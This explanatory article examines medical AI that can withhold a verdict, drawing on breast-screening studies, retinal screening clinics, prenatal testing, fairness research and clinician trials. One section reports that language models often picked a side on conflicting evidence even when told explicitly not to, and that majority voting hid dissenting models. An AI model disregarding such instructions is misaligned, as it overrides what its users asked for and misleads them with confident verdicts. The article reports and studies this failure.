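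With realistic human errors, the system kept at least 95% of the relevant studies and postponed 2% to 3% of records. Training the model on random labels made it useless, but the system still kept 97.5% of the relevant studies because people took over the work. It postponed 12.6% of records in that test. When the simulated human tended to make the same errors as the model, the system kept less than 90% of the relevant studies. Conflicts and postponements both stayed low, so this failure was less visible than that of the useless model.

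This conference abstract comes from a company that works on such software, and it does not give exact figures for the conflicts. But the mechanism does not depend on those figures, and the same thing could happen in a clinic where the reviewer sees the AI's answer first.

Agreement between signals is more informative when the signals are independent. In four of the five British services, the second human reader could see the first reader's decision, so some of their agreement may have come from imitation. A programme can make its signals more independent by hiding the first decision from the second reader, or by choosing signals that use different information, such as an image and a blood test. It also has to check a random sample of cases where the signals agreed, because shared errors never reach arbitration.

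### Language models that pick a side

A developer could let a language model combine all the evidence and answer "conflicting" where appropriate. Xu tested this with claims from a fact-checking dataset. The models could answer that the evidence supported a claim, refuted it, conflicted or was insufficient. Xu told them when to answer "conflicting", gave three examples, and instructed them not to pick a side in such cases.

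Four models from 2025 and 2026 picked a side on 21.3% to 48.0% of the 150 claims that the dataset labels as conflicting. With neutral instructions that only named the four answers, the share rose to about 60%. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but not for patients with lung disease who wear a tight mask for a long time. A panel of three models answered "refuted" with an average confidence of 0.96.

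The models' failure to detect the conflict explains only part of this. Xu gave two of the models the same evidence again and asked only whether it conflicted. They answered yes for about two-thirds of the claims on which they had picked a side. A confidence threshold would not have caught many of the errors either, since the panel's average confidence was 0.90 when it wrongly picked a side and 0.93 when it was right to do so.

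Majority voting also hid some conflicts. The panel wrongly picked a side on 28 of the 150 claims. In 13 of the 27 errors with a full set of votes, two models had outvoted one that declined to pick a side. A stricter rule, which returned "conflicting" if any model did, reduced these errors from 18.7% to 10.0% of claims. But it also lowered accuracy on claims with one-sided evidence from 78% to 67%, because it wrongly labeled some of them as conflicting.

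The claims were not clinical, and nobody has independently checked the dataset's "conflicting" labels, so the rates may not carry over to medical records. The models also picked a side on many claims with insufficient evidence, so the problem is not specific to conflict. Still, it is safer to record each signal's result separately and use ordinary code to detect when two of them conflict. The code can return "conflicting" whenever that happens, which the language models did not do consistently even under explicit instructions.

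## What happened when AI in breast screening could withhold a verdict?

Researchers used old mammograms to simulate screening with software that could withhold a verdict before radiologists used such software on their patients. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) called this design "decision referral" in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*. The software classifies examinations with very low or very high scores and refers those between its two thresholds to a radiologist.

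The main test used 82,851 examinations from two German screening sites that had supplied no training images. The researchers weighted the results to match the real share of cancers. The last three rows of the table show three of the threshold pairs they could choose.

| Who decides | Correctly ruled normal by software | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | None | 87.2% | 93.4% |
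| Software, on every case | 91.3% | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Decision referral, main setting | 63.0% | 89.8% | 94.3% |
| Decision referral, more normal rulings and fewer warnings | 73.8% | 86.8% | 95.9% |
| Decision referral, fewer normal rulings and more warnings | 44.5% | 93.3% | 91.0% |

The software was less accurate than a single radiologist when it had to decide every case, but more accurate than radiologists on the cases where it was confident. With the main pair of thresholds, the software decided those cases and radiologists decided the rest. Together they did better than the radiologist alone on both measures.

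The simulation assumed that radiologists would accept every confident suggestion, including wrong ones that labelled a woman with cancer as normal or warned about a healthy woman. Leibig and colleagues argue that real radiologists would correct some of these errors, which would improve the results. But radiologists can also reject correct warnings, which would make the results worse.

The sensitivities also look higher than they would if all cancers had been counted, because the data contained only those that screening had found. Two readers together would have had a sensitivity of 100% by definition. Vara, which makes the software, paid for the study and employed several of its authors.

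### What did the software do in PRAIM?

PRAIM deployed Vara's software at 12 German screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that 463,094 women aged 50 to 69 were screened, 260,739 of them with AI support. After the researchers excluded 1,276 women with cancelled examinations or missing outcomes, the control group had 201,079 women.

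The software tagged cases it classified as normal with high confidence. The tag appeared in the radiologists' worklist, so they saw it before opening the images. For cases it classified as suspicious with high confidence, the software showed a warning only if the radiologist judged the images normal. The warning marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. The software gave no prediction for the remaining cases.

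| Software's output | Examinations in the AI group | Share | Median reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 154,891 | 59.4% | 16 seconds |
| No prediction | 101,889 | 39.1% | 30 seconds |
| Suspicious | 3,959 | 1.5% | 99 seconds |

Coverage was therefore about 61%, but none of the software's verdicts took effect without a radiologist. Two radiologists read every examination, whatever the software's output, and if either found it suspicious, a consensus conference (the German form of arbitration) decided whether to recall the woman.

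The reading times do not show how much time the software saved. The researchers could measure them only in the AI group, and a plainly normal mammogram is probably quicker to read with or without a tag.

After statistical adjustment, the cancer detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Among recalled women, 17.9% had cancer in the AI group and 14.9% in the control group.

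More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, whose detection rate rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. The rate for invasive cancer rose from 4.8 to 5.2, which could be due to chance. Part of the gain may be overdiagnosis, because some in situ cancers would never have become invasive.

### Cancers after a warning

Of the 3,959 suspicious examinations, 2,233 triggered a visible warning because a radiologist using the software had judged them normal. Radiologists accepted 1,077 (48%) of these warnings, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, about 12% of all cancers found in the AI group. More than a third of the women recalled after an accepted warning had cancer, about twice the proportion among recalled women in general.

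The researchers' statement that screening would otherwise have missed these 204 cancers may be too strong. A second radiologist read the same images and might have caught some of the cancers without the warning, since one suspicious reading was enough to bring a case to the consensus conference.

Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 warnings, so the assumption behind the 2022 simulation was wrong more than half the time. Some rejections spared healthy women a recall, but others may have dismissed a cancer. The researchers left the question of missed cancers to a follow-up of two to three years.

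### Cancers among cases marked normal

Radiologists recalled 1,905 of the 154,891 women in the AI group whose examinations the software tagged as normal, and found 20 cancers. A radiologist who trusted every normal tag would have missed these cancers. The software also computed a result for each woman in the control group, so the two groups can be compared.

| Examinations tagged normal | AI group | Control group |
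|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Recalls per 1,000 | 12.3 | 10.8 |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

At the control group's rate, radiologists in the AI group would have found about 36 cancers instead of 20. The normal tag may have made them less careful. But the numbers are small enough that chance could explain much of the gap, and so could the way examinations were sorted into the two groups. An examination counted as AI-supported only if a radiologist submitted the report in Vara's viewer. If a radiologist saw something suspicious in an examination tagged normal and switched to the usual viewer to report it, any cancer found could count towards the control group.

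The researchers suggest that normal tags may help lower recall, because radiologists are less likely to recall a healthy woman whose images carry one. These raw figures do not support that, since recall among tagged cases was slightly higher in the AI group. However, differences between the radiologists could explain the higher rate.

### How did women come to be in each group?

PRAIM was not a randomized study. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer, and a woman was counted in the AI group if at least one of her two readers used it. Only one reader used it for 152,970 of the 260,739 women in that group.

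During the study, the researchers learned that the choice of viewer sometimes depended on the software's output. Some radiologists used the AI viewer to read the cases tagged normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest. They switched because the AI viewer at first lacked a tool for enlarging all four images at once, and because notes made in one viewer did not display properly in the other during a consensus conference. Because of this switching, cases tagged normal made up 59.4% of the AI group but 53.3% of the control group, so the control group contained more of the women who were likely to have cancer.

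The researchers changed their analysis plan to correct for this. They estimated how likely each examination was to be read with AI, based on the pair of radiologists and whether the software had tagged it normal. They then gave the most weight to examinations that were about as likely to be read with AI as without it.

| | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers per 1,000, before adjustment | 6.4 | 6.0 |
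| Cancers per 1,000, after adjustment | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls per 1,000, before adjustment | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls per 1,000, after adjustment | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The adjustment more than doubled the gain in detection and reversed the difference in recall. Such a large adjustment could still be right, because the raw comparison was clearly unfair. Further adjustment for age, breast density and previous screening left the gain in detection at 17.6%. But the main conclusions depend on a statistical model that can correct only for differences the researchers measured.

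They also tested the model on a placebo, an intervention that could have no effect, and found a difference of 0.8%, with a confidence interval from −9.9% to 11.6%. They concluded that no bias remained, but the interval is wide enough that bias could still account for much of the 17.6% gain.

### How MASAI used a risk score

The Swedish MASAI trial avoided this problem by assigning women at random. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that a computer allocated 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists after the images had been taken. The radiologists knew which group they were reading, but they rolled a die before each session to decide which group it would be.

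The trial used a different product, Transpara, which gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The readers could see the score and, for scores of 8 and above, display marks on suspicious areas. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues broke down the results for the first 39,996 women in the AI group, 306 of whom had no score.

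| Risk score | Readers | Examinations | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |

A second reading of the low-scoring cases could have found few additional cancers unless the first radiologist had missed most of the cancers among them. Over the whole trial, only 7.2% of examinations in the AI group had a score of 10. Radiologists made 61,248 readings in that group, 44.2% fewer than the 109,692 in the control group. The number of consensus meetings was nearly the same in both groups. The trial did not measure how long the readings took.

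Screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, or 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 women. The AI group had only seven more false alarms, 772 compared with 765.

MASAI is often cited alongside PRAIM, but its software never withheld a verdict. The score determined how many people read the images, and a radiologist decided the result in every case. A score of 5 was not an abstention, since it led to the same single reading as a score of 1. The extra attention also went to different women than under decision referral, where radiologists concentrate on cases with uncertain software results. MASAI's second reader looked at the highest-risk cases, including those where the software had high confidence of cancer.

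The closest thing to an abstention in MASAI was a missing score, which occurred in 368 examinations, mostly because the software failed. These examinations went to standard reading. This is a safer default than the unattended queue in the apixaban example because a missing output led to more human attention.

The radiologists could also disagree with a high score. Under the trial's instructions, they were to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of the women the software placed in this category.

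### Interval cancers

A higher detection rate may reflect overdiagnosis rather than fewer missed cancers, so researchers also count interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) defines these as breast cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

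Only some interval cancers are reading errors. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the screening images of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and found visible signs in 37 (31%). The other 82 showed nothing abnormal even in retrospect, perhaps because the tumour was still too small or grew after the visit. No threshold for abstaining would have prevented most of these interval cancers, since the reviewer would have seen nothing abnormal.

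The interval cancer rate was MASAI's main outcome.

| | AI-supported | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial set out to show that AI-supported screening would not raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20%. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial met its aim. It did not show that AI prevents interval cancers, because the difference could be due to chance.

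The difference in sensitivity is statistically significant but needs careful interpretation, because screening with AI found 76 more cancers, while only 11 fewer interval cancers appeared afterwards. The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, so screening found 338 of 420 known cancers in the AI group and 262 of 355 in the control group.

Because the groups were assigned at random, they should have contained about the same number of cancers. The other 65 may be slow-growing tumours that a later screening round would have found, tumours that would never have caused symptoms (overdiagnosis), or a result of chance. Finding the slow-growing tumours sooner would be a benefit if earlier treatment helped.

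*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, favours the more hopeful reading because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. There was also no increase in low-grade cancer in situ. But the largest increase among invasive cancers, from 67 to 100, was in the lowest grade, which tends to grow slowly. Results from the next screening round should help settle the question, since earlier detection ought to leave fewer cancers to find.

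MASAI's results may not apply to every programme. The radiologists all worked at one centre, most had long experience, and they used one make of scanner and one AI product. They also recalled only about 2% of women, roughly half the rate in PRAIM.

### Did the option to abstain make the difference?

Neither study can isolate the effect of abstaining. In PRAIM, one group of radiologists had software that tagged some exams as normal, gave warnings and withheld some predictions, while the other group had none of these features. The 204 cancers suggest that the warnings contributed much of the gain. Where the software gave no prediction, the radiologists read the images much as they would have without it, unless the missing tag influenced them. MASAI's software had no option to abstain, so its results cannot show what abstaining adds.

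A trial of abstention would randomly assign women to two versions of the same software, one that gives a verdict on every case and one that can withhold one. The 2022 study compared two such versions, and the one that referred uncertain cases did better. But the study was a simulation, and radiologists decided the referred cases in that version but no cases in the other. A fair trial would give both groups the same access to radiologists.

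### Is a normal result safe if no clinician reads the images?

Neither study shows whether software could safely clear women without a radiologist, either. In PRAIM, two radiologists read every case the software tagged normal, and in MASAI, at least one read every case with a low score.

The PRAIM researchers calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the cases tagged normal. Reading work would have fallen by 56.7%. Compared with the control group, recall would have been 15.0% lower and cancer detection still 16.7% higher. In the AI group, leaving the tagged cases unread would have missed the 20 cancers that radiologists found among them and avoided 1,885 false alarms, or 94 for each cancer. In the control group, the ratio is about 45 to one. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, as in the earlier example, leaving these images unread would be the better choice at either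 ratio.

This calculation leaves out, among other things, the women with a normal tag whose cancer both the software and the radiologists missed. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the German programme detected only about 70% of cancers at screening between 2011 and 2016. At that rate, about 720 further cancers would have been found later in PRAIM's AI group. If a tenth of them had carried a normal tag, that would be 72 women, compared with the 20 whose cancers the radiologists caught despite a normal tag. Reading the images did not help these 72 women, so they do not weaken the case for leaving normal cases unread. But a programme would need to know how many such women there are before it could tell a woman how reliable an automatic normal result is.

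The calculation also assumes that radiologists would read the remaining images as they do now, although a much larger share of them would show cancer. Radiologists also sometimes act on information that is not in the image. Among the MASAI women with scores from 1 to 9 in the first analysis, 114 of the 440 recalls were for symptoms the women had reported, such as a lump. An automatic system would need another way to get this information. It would also need a way to detect when its threshold had gone out of date. In London, comparison with human readers revealed this problem.

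The editorial *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Chae and Yao, 2026) describes a Norwegian study of 30,724 three-dimensional mammograms. If radiologists had read only the scans the AI rated high-risk, their workload would have fallen by about 70%, and screening would have missed 2.7% of the cancers it had actually found. This was another calculation on scans that people had already read. A direct test would require sending some women home on the AI's result alone and counting their interval cancers over the next two years.

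## What does too much abstention cost patients?

In PRAIM and MASAI, a woman had no reason to notice if the software withheld a verdict or failed to produce a score, because radiologists read her images anyway. In eye screening for diabetic retinopathy, an abstention can mean a second trip, and saving patients a trip is the main attraction of using AI there. *Using AI as Gatekeeper or Second Opinion* (Dai and Singh, 2024) reports that fewer than 15% of Americans with diabetes get the recommended yearly screening, mainly because appointments with the few available specialists are costly and inconvenient. With an autonomous system, a nurse can photograph the retinas during an ordinary diabetes check-up, and the patient gets a result before leaving.

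### The "insufficient quality" result

*The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* (Krogh, Ørskov and colleagues, 2026) tested RetinaLyze, a Danish system that counts red spots on the retina and returns a colour within about 15 seconds. Green means no signs of retinopathy, yellow means a few, and red means more than three. Grey is an abstention, returned when the image quality is insufficient.

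Staff in the Danish study were told to retake a photograph after a grey result. If a clinic cannot get a usable image, the patient usually has to go elsewhere. *Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care* (2026) reports that Johns Hopkins Medicine's primary care sites referred patients with non-diagnostic results just as they referred those with positive ones. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in healthcare in Aotearoa New Zealand* (Dobson, Jin and Whittaker, 2026) describes a New Zealand pilot in which patients with unusable images could be called back for another session.

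Suppose a 68-year-old farm worker gets a grey result because a cataract clouds his eye. The clinic refers him to a hospital two hours away. He loses a day's wages and waits several weeks, and he may worry that he is going blind. If he doesn't go, nobody will have examined his retinas, but the clinic's records may still count him as screened.

### What happened in the Thai clinics?

The best-known account of how too much abstention affects patients is *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020). It is based on observations of and interviews with nurses at 11 Thai clinics that were trying out Google's software for diabetic retinopathy. Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes, and a patient could wait up to 10 weeks for a specialist elsewhere to read their retinal photographs. In principle,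 the software could give a result in under 10 minutes.

Google had trained the software on high-quality scans and designed it to reject images below a quality threshold, but the nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, the software rejected more than a fifth of the images, and patients with rejected images were told they would have to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. This frustrated the nurses, especially when they saw no sign of disease in the photograph. They sometimes retook or edited rejected images, and Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reports that each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload.

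NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* reports that some nurses discouraged patients from taking part because a referral could require time, money and travel. The quality threshold therefore also affected people whose eyes the software never analyzed.

*Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) reports that partway through the study, eye specialists began reviewing the rejected images alongside the patients' medical records, instead of the system referring everyone automatically. The software abstained as before, but fewer people had to travel because of an abstention.

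### How many images are unreadable now?

The share of ungradable images varies widely. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence for Diabetic Retinopathy*, a review of AI eye screening in practice, found that between 3% and 24% of images were ungradable in most studies that reported a figure. Much depends on who takes the photographs. In an American study covered by The Hospitalist, 42.5% of photographs were ungradable in primary care, where medical assistants took them, compared with 14.5% in specialty clinics, which had a trained photographer.

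People and software also disagree about which images are readable. The table also includes *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025), a study from a community health centre in northern India.

| | Unreadable to people | Unreadable to the software |
|---|---|---|
| Danish general practices | 68 images (18.6%) | None |
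| Indian health centre | 50 of 686 eyes (7.3%) | 4 eyes (0.6%) |
| One study in the review | 16% of images | 36% of images |

The software in the last row abstained more than twice as often as the ophthalmologist. In Denmark and India, the software almost never abstained and gave verdicts on photographs that trained graders could not read.

The Danish results show how accurate such verdicts were. Krogh and colleagues calculated accuracy with and without 62 of the unreadable images, so the difference between the two sets of counts shows how the software did on those 62. When ophthalmologists examined the same eyes properly, they found retinopathy in four, and the software had called two of those normal. It gave a false alarm for only two of the other 58. A program that counts red spots may find none in a blurred picture and so return green. Four diseased eyes are too few to estimate a miss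 rate, but missed disease is the dangerous kind of error in screening.

### Do people attend after a referral?

Many patients do not follow up on a referral, even when the software has found disease. Duggal and colleagues referred 64 people with at least moderate retinopathy or swelling at the centre of the retina. A month later they reached 28 by telephone, of whom nine had seen someone about their eyes. Five people had gone to facilities with no eye care. Of the 19 who had not gone, 11 gave the harvest as the reason.

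| Group | Attended |
|---|---|
| India, referred after an abnormal result | 9 of 64 confirmed (14%), with 36 not reached |
| Rwanda, advised after human grading | 39.6% |
| Rwanda, advised immediately | 51.5% |
| Young Americans with an abnormal AI result | 64% |
| Denmark, everyone in the study | 183 of 220 (83%) |

The Rwandan figures are from a randomized trial described in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*. The trial assigned 275 people who needed a referral either to hear the AI's result immediately or to wait for a human grader. Hearing the result immediately raised attendance by about 12 percentage points, though the difference was only just statistically significant. The Danish figure is high partly because the participants had volunteered for research. The eye clinic also phoned them within 14 days, offered a choice of dates and paid for their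 transport.

The American figure is from the ACCESS trial. According to *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases*, every participant offered the AI examination at a diabetes visit completed it, while only 22% of the control group completed an eye examination after conventional referral and education. A young person whose AI examination gives no result is in much the same position as the control group.

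These figures mainly describe people with abnormal results or ordinary study participants. Patients may be less likely to attend after an abstention, since an unreadable photograph sounds less urgent than signs of disease. The Johns Hopkins researchers, who combined positive and non-diagnostic results, found that patients referred through the AI were more likely to reach a specialist than those referred by a clinician, particularly African American patients. The Ophthalmologist's *AI Boosts Diabetic Eye Care Access* cautions that this was a retrospective study in one health system and cannot establish the cause.

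### Would a forced verdict be better?

Suppose a system abstains on 2,000 people, 30 of whom have retinopathy that needs treatment, and the programme refers them all to a clinic. If 40% never attend, 12 of the 30 cases go undetected. If the clinician misses 10% of the 18 who do attend, the total rises to 13.8 missed cases. If the software instead had to classify all these images, with a sensitivity of 70%, it would miss 9.

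That comparison unfairly favours the forced verdict, because the 21 people the software correctly flags must still visit the same clinic to be diagnosed and treated. If 40% of them also stay away and the clinician again misses 10% of those who attend, 11.3 people get a diagnosis and 18.7 cases are missed. With attendance after an abstention still at 60%, forcing a verdict would find more disease only if at least 86% of the people it flagged attended.

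With a specificity of 80%, the forced verdict would also wrongly flag 394 of the 1,970 people without the disease. But the abstentions send all 1,970 to the clinic, so here the forced verdict spares most of them a referral.

The last row of the next table adds a same-day repeat test, for example with drops that widen the pupils. The assumptions are that the repeat gives a readable image for 70% of the people retested, including 70% of those with the disease, and that the software then has 90% sensitivity and specificity. The programme refers everyone whose image is still unreadable.

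| Policy | Healthy people referred | Healthy people who travel | Cases diagnosed | Cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refer everyone | 1,970 | 1,182 | 16.2 | 13.8 |
| Force a verdict | 394 | 236 | 11.3 | 18.7 |
| Repeat, then refer the rest | 729 | 437 | 15.1 | 14.9 |

Referring everyone finds about five more cases than forcing a verdict, but adds roughly 195 unnecessary trips for each extra case. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how the threshold rule weighs a miss against an unnecessary trip. If a miss were only 20 times as bad, forcing a verdict would be better, but a programme trying to prevent blindness may well choose a much higher ratio. The repeat test finds nearly as many cases as referring everyone, with about 745 fewer trips.

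Better attendance would also reduce missed cases. If 80% of people attended instead of 60%, referring everyone would miss only 8.4 cases, fewer than the forced verdict would miss even if every person it flagged were diagnosed correctly.

### Who gets no result?

The example assumes that people with unreadable images are as likely to have the disease after a failed repeat test as before it. In practice, whatever makes the images unreadable may be related to the disease.

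Prenatal blood screening examines fragments of DNA in a pregnant woman's blood to estimate the chance that the fetus has an extra chromosome. Most fragments are the woman's own, but a small share comes from the placenta. If that share is too low, the laboratory reports no result, which is called a "no-call". Heavier women get more no-calls because more of their own DNA circulates in their blood. But a no-call can also be a warning sign, because some chromosomal conditions, such as trisomy 18 (an extra copy of chromosome 18), often come with a small placenta, which releases less DNA.

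An invented example shows how strong the warning could be. Suppose 40 of 10,000 pregnancies have such a condition, and the test fails in 15% of these and 3% of the others. The laboratory then issues about 305 no-calls, 6 of them for affected pregnancies. The chance of a condition is 2% after a no-call, five times the 0.4% before the test, so treating a no-call as a normal result would be a serious mistake. A second blood sample often works, because the placenta's share rises as the pregnancy advances, but the woman loses time in which she could have had a diagnostic test. The second sample is also more likely to fail if she is heavier.

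Unreadable eye images are also more common in some patients than in others. In the Indian study, 21 of the 50 eyes that graders could not read had cataracts. In Denmark, patients with unreadable images had a mean age of 62.7, compared with 59.3 for the whole sample. The review of AI eye screening lists cataract or other clouding as an obstacle in six studies and small pupils in two. A cataract can itself impair sight and is treatable, so a person whose image is unreadable because of one has a reason to see an eye specialist even if the retina is healthy, and a green result would remove that reason.

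Ethnicity can also matter. Dobson and colleagues report that retinal pigmentation affected how suitable the software was for their patients, even though one of the tools was developed with New Zealand data. The pilot was meant to help Pacific peoples, whose screening rates were already low, and needing a second visit could defeat that purpose.

### Can abstaining widen the gap between groups?

Abstention can widen the gaps in accuracy between groups of patients, even if it makes the system more accurate on average. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested models that abstain when their confidence is low. One of the five tasks was to detect fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube instead of the fluid. That model does badly on patients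 who have fluid but no tube, and they may still need a diagnosis.

Abstention can make this worse. In an invented example, each group has 100 patients with fluid, and the model abstains on those it is least confident about.

| | Chest tube | No chest tube |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without abstention | 90 of 100 (90%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| Correct with abstention | 80 of 82 (98%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |

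Overall accuracy rises from 75% to 82%, but it falls for patients without a tube because many errors on them are made with high confidence. These patients also receive fewer than half as many verdicts.

Jones and colleagues found mixed results. On the X-rays, accuracy for the worst-served group rose at first as the model abstained more, then fell. On a language task, when the model abstained on half the cases, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst-served group, but from 77% to 95% for the next worst. On a task about hair colour in photographs, accuracy for the worst-served group started below 50% and fell steadily as the model abstained more.

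Jones and colleagues propose reducing the accuracy gap between groups before adding the option to abstain. They trained models with group DRO, which minimises the error of whichever group is doing worst. Abstaining then improved accuracy for every group, though small gaps remained on the X-rays. Group DRO requires the developer to know each training patient's group. The researchers also left open how to measure both the burden of abstentions and how fairly they are distributed across groups.

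Later work addresses parts of that question. The system in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) abstains on predictions that look discriminatory as well as on uncertain ones. This reduced differences in error rates between demographic groups in data on criminal reoffending, not medical data. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) proposes abstaining only when the data contradict both possible answers for a subgroup, so that the system does not abstain on a group merely because it is small. In medical imaging, *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) argues for weighing accuracy, equity between groups and clinicians' workload together, and notes that existing fairness benchmarks leave out deferral to clinicians.

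Equal abstention rates across groups are hard to achieve and not always desirable. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) proves that two groups have equal coverage at every threshold only if the system's score is statistically independent of the group. Even then, accuracy could differ between the groups. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025), a study of software that predicts pupils' answers in mathematics, found abstention rates of 15% to 18% for younger pupils and 22% to 29% for older ones. It does not treat the difference as unfair, because the older pupils probably had harder questions.

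The same argument applies to cataracts, which make the retina harder to see. To equalise abstention between people with and without cataracts, a programme would have to guess about some cloudy images or abstain on some clear ones. But even when abstention is justified, the patient may have to pay to travel to another appointment. It seems fairer to accept unequal abstention rates and put more effort into getting a result for the people affected.

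### Getting a result without a second journey

Forcing a verdict on poor data harms the same patients that abstentions inconvenience, as the two cases missed in the Danish study illustrate. The alternative is to get patients from an abstention to a reliable verdict faster. None of these studies compares the possible remedies directly, but the causes of failure suggest where each would work.

When the problem is the photograph, retaking it the same day is the least burdensome option for the patient. Duggal and colleagues had patients sit in a dark room for at least two minutes to widen their pupils before a trained optometrist took the pictures. Drops widen the pupils more reliably than darkness, but they blur the patient's vision for some hours and require staff authorized to give them. Dobson and colleagues found that new camera operators needed several weeks of on-site support before they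 could take good images confidently.

Repeating the photograph is less useful when a patient has a dense cataract, because the second photograph is taken through the same cloudy lens. A different test, or an examination by an on-site optometrist, is more likely to succeed. Either option costs more per patient, so a small clinic might offer it only on certain days.

A specialist can also read the images the software rejects remotely, as in the revised Thai procedure. In the study where the software rejected 36% of images and the ophthalmologist 16%, the ophthalmologist must have been able to read at least 20 of every 36 images the software rejected. Remote reading could therefore have spared more than half of the affected patients a trip caused only by the software's abstention, if the specialist's queue was short enough.

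Some patients will still have to travel. The Danish arrangements of a prompt telephone call, a choice of dates and paid transport are a reasonable model for them. The programme should keep the case open until someone has examined the eye.

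## What happens to cases that are passed to a clinician?

When the software abstains on a case in a simulation, researchers usually use the decision a clinician originally recorded without any software. This assumes that clinicians decide the same way after an abstention as they would with no AI, and that somebody has time to read the case.

### Does an abstention restore ordinary care?

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested the first assumption with 259 clinicians from nine US states. The study is about hospital treatment, not screening. The patients were short of breath because of acute respiratory failure, which often results from pneumonia, heart failure or COPD (chronic obstructive pulmonary disease). A patient may have more than one of these diseases, or none. The treatments are antibiotics for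 pneumonia, diuretics (drugs that remove excess fluid) for heart failure and steroids for COPD.

Each clinician worked through nine written cases from a set based on 45 real patients. The first three came without AI. In the other six, an AI scored each disease from 0 to 100, and three of these cases had at least one score that was likely to mislead. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see the misleading scores and 134 to see the message "the model defers to you" instead. Both groups saw all the other scores.

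The table covers only the diseases with misleading scores.

| | No AI | Misleading scores shown | Misleading scores hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the AI's misleading scores prevented the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than they did without AI. They missed 31 of every 100 needed treatments without AI and 42 when it abstained, an increase of 35%. The pattern was similar for diagnoses. Accuracy was 66% without AI, 56% with misleading scores and 64% with the scores hidden, but clinicians missed 46% of diagnoses when the scores were hidden, compared with 39% without AI. That 18% increase could be due to chance.

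The clinicians were still slightly more accurate overall with the tool than without it. On the diseases where the AI was mostly right, the group with hidden scores made 83% of treatment decisions correctly, compared with 76% without AI. If both kinds of disease are weighted by their number in the 45 cases, accuracy was about 73% without AI, 75% with every score shown and 77% with the misleading scores hidden.

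No hospital could reproduce that last figure, because the researchers knew the correct diagnoses when they chose which scores to hide. They hid 28 of the 135 scores, and only about a tenth of those 28 were right. A real system would have to estimate which of its predictions were wrong, so it would show some misleading scores and hide more good ones. The advantage of choosing by hand is that it separates how clinicians react to an abstention from how well the software decides when to abstain.

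Another weakness of the comparison with no AI is that the cases without AI always came first, so some of the later misses may reflect tiredness or haste. The random assignment supports only the comparison between the two AI groups, which missed needed treatments about equally often.

### Why might an abstention look like a sign of health?

The clinicians in the second group had to confirm before continuing that a deferral did not indicate whether the patient had the disease. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some may still have read it as the absence of a diagnosis, and that the visible scores may have made the other diseases come to mind more easily.

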